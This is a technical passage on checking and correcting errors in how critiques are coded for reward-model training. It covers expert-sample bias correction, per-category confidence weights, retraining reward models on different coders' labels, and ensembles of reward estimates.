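Suppose the model applies the code "missing source" to 12% of 50,000 critiques. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, the model applies it to 11% and experts apply it to 15%. The corrected rate is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. If the experts' codes differ from the model's on about 8% of the sample, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 if the project used only the experts' codes. Combining the two sets of codes therefore removes the model's average bias and gives a more precise estimate than the experts' codes alone.

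The reward needs a code for each critique, and the corrected total doesn't show which critiques the model got wrong. A project can partly make up for this by calculating how often the experts confirm the model's codes for different kinds of critique. If they confirm 95% of its "negative" codes for short critiques but only 55% for long ones, training can use 0.95 and 0.55 as the probability that a critique is negative, instead of treating every "negative" code as certain. This weakens the false preference against answers that attract long comments, but only if the project compares long and short critiques and the sample has enough of each.

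Experts' codes can also serve as examples for the model. When Granqvist and colleagues gave their best-performing judge examples the experts had graded, its agreement with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86. But the majority vote isn't always a sound standard. For the quality the experts had interpreted so differently, it mostly reflected the more lenient readings.

Experts can misread comments too, so it makes sense to have the annotators themselves check part of the expert sample. Otherwise the correction may only replace the model's interpretation with the experts'.

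### Retraining with different codes

The most direct way to test whether coding errors matter is to train several reward models, each on a different coder's codes for the same critiques, and compare how they rank new answers. Because training involves chance, even models trained on identical codes will differ somewhat. To measure that difference, the project also needs reward models trained on the same codes from different random starting points. If those models disagree on 4% of answer pairs, while models trained on different coders' codes disagree on 15%, most of the variation comes from the coding.

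This comparison needs more than an overall test score. In *Aligning to Illusions*, reward models absorbed unstable labels without any visible change in the standard metrics. A better test includes pairs of answers that differ in one important respect, such as whether the dose is correct. Two coders' reward models might agree on 95% of ordinary pairs but disagree on half of the dangerous ones. The developer would then know to spend money on the danger code before trying to raise agreement about brevity.

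Training several reward models takes more computation than calculating kappa. When a team suspects a particular kind of error, Reidsma and Carletta suggest simulating it. A developer could take a set of carefully checked codes, change the codes of some long critiques to negative, and see how much error it takes before the reward model starts to penalize the answers those critiques describe.

Another way to limit the damage is to train with several reward estimates. Yan and colleagues combine the estimate their system is most confident about with the lowest one, so that the policy gets less reward for an answer when the estimates conflict. This can protect against gaps in the data and chance variation in training, but all the estimates come from the same labels and can all repeat the labels' mistakes.

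Comparing coders can also miss errors they share. If they all treat long critiques as negative, replacing one coder's codes with another's won't change the reward model, so at least one of the reward models should be trained on codes that the annotators assigned to their own comments.
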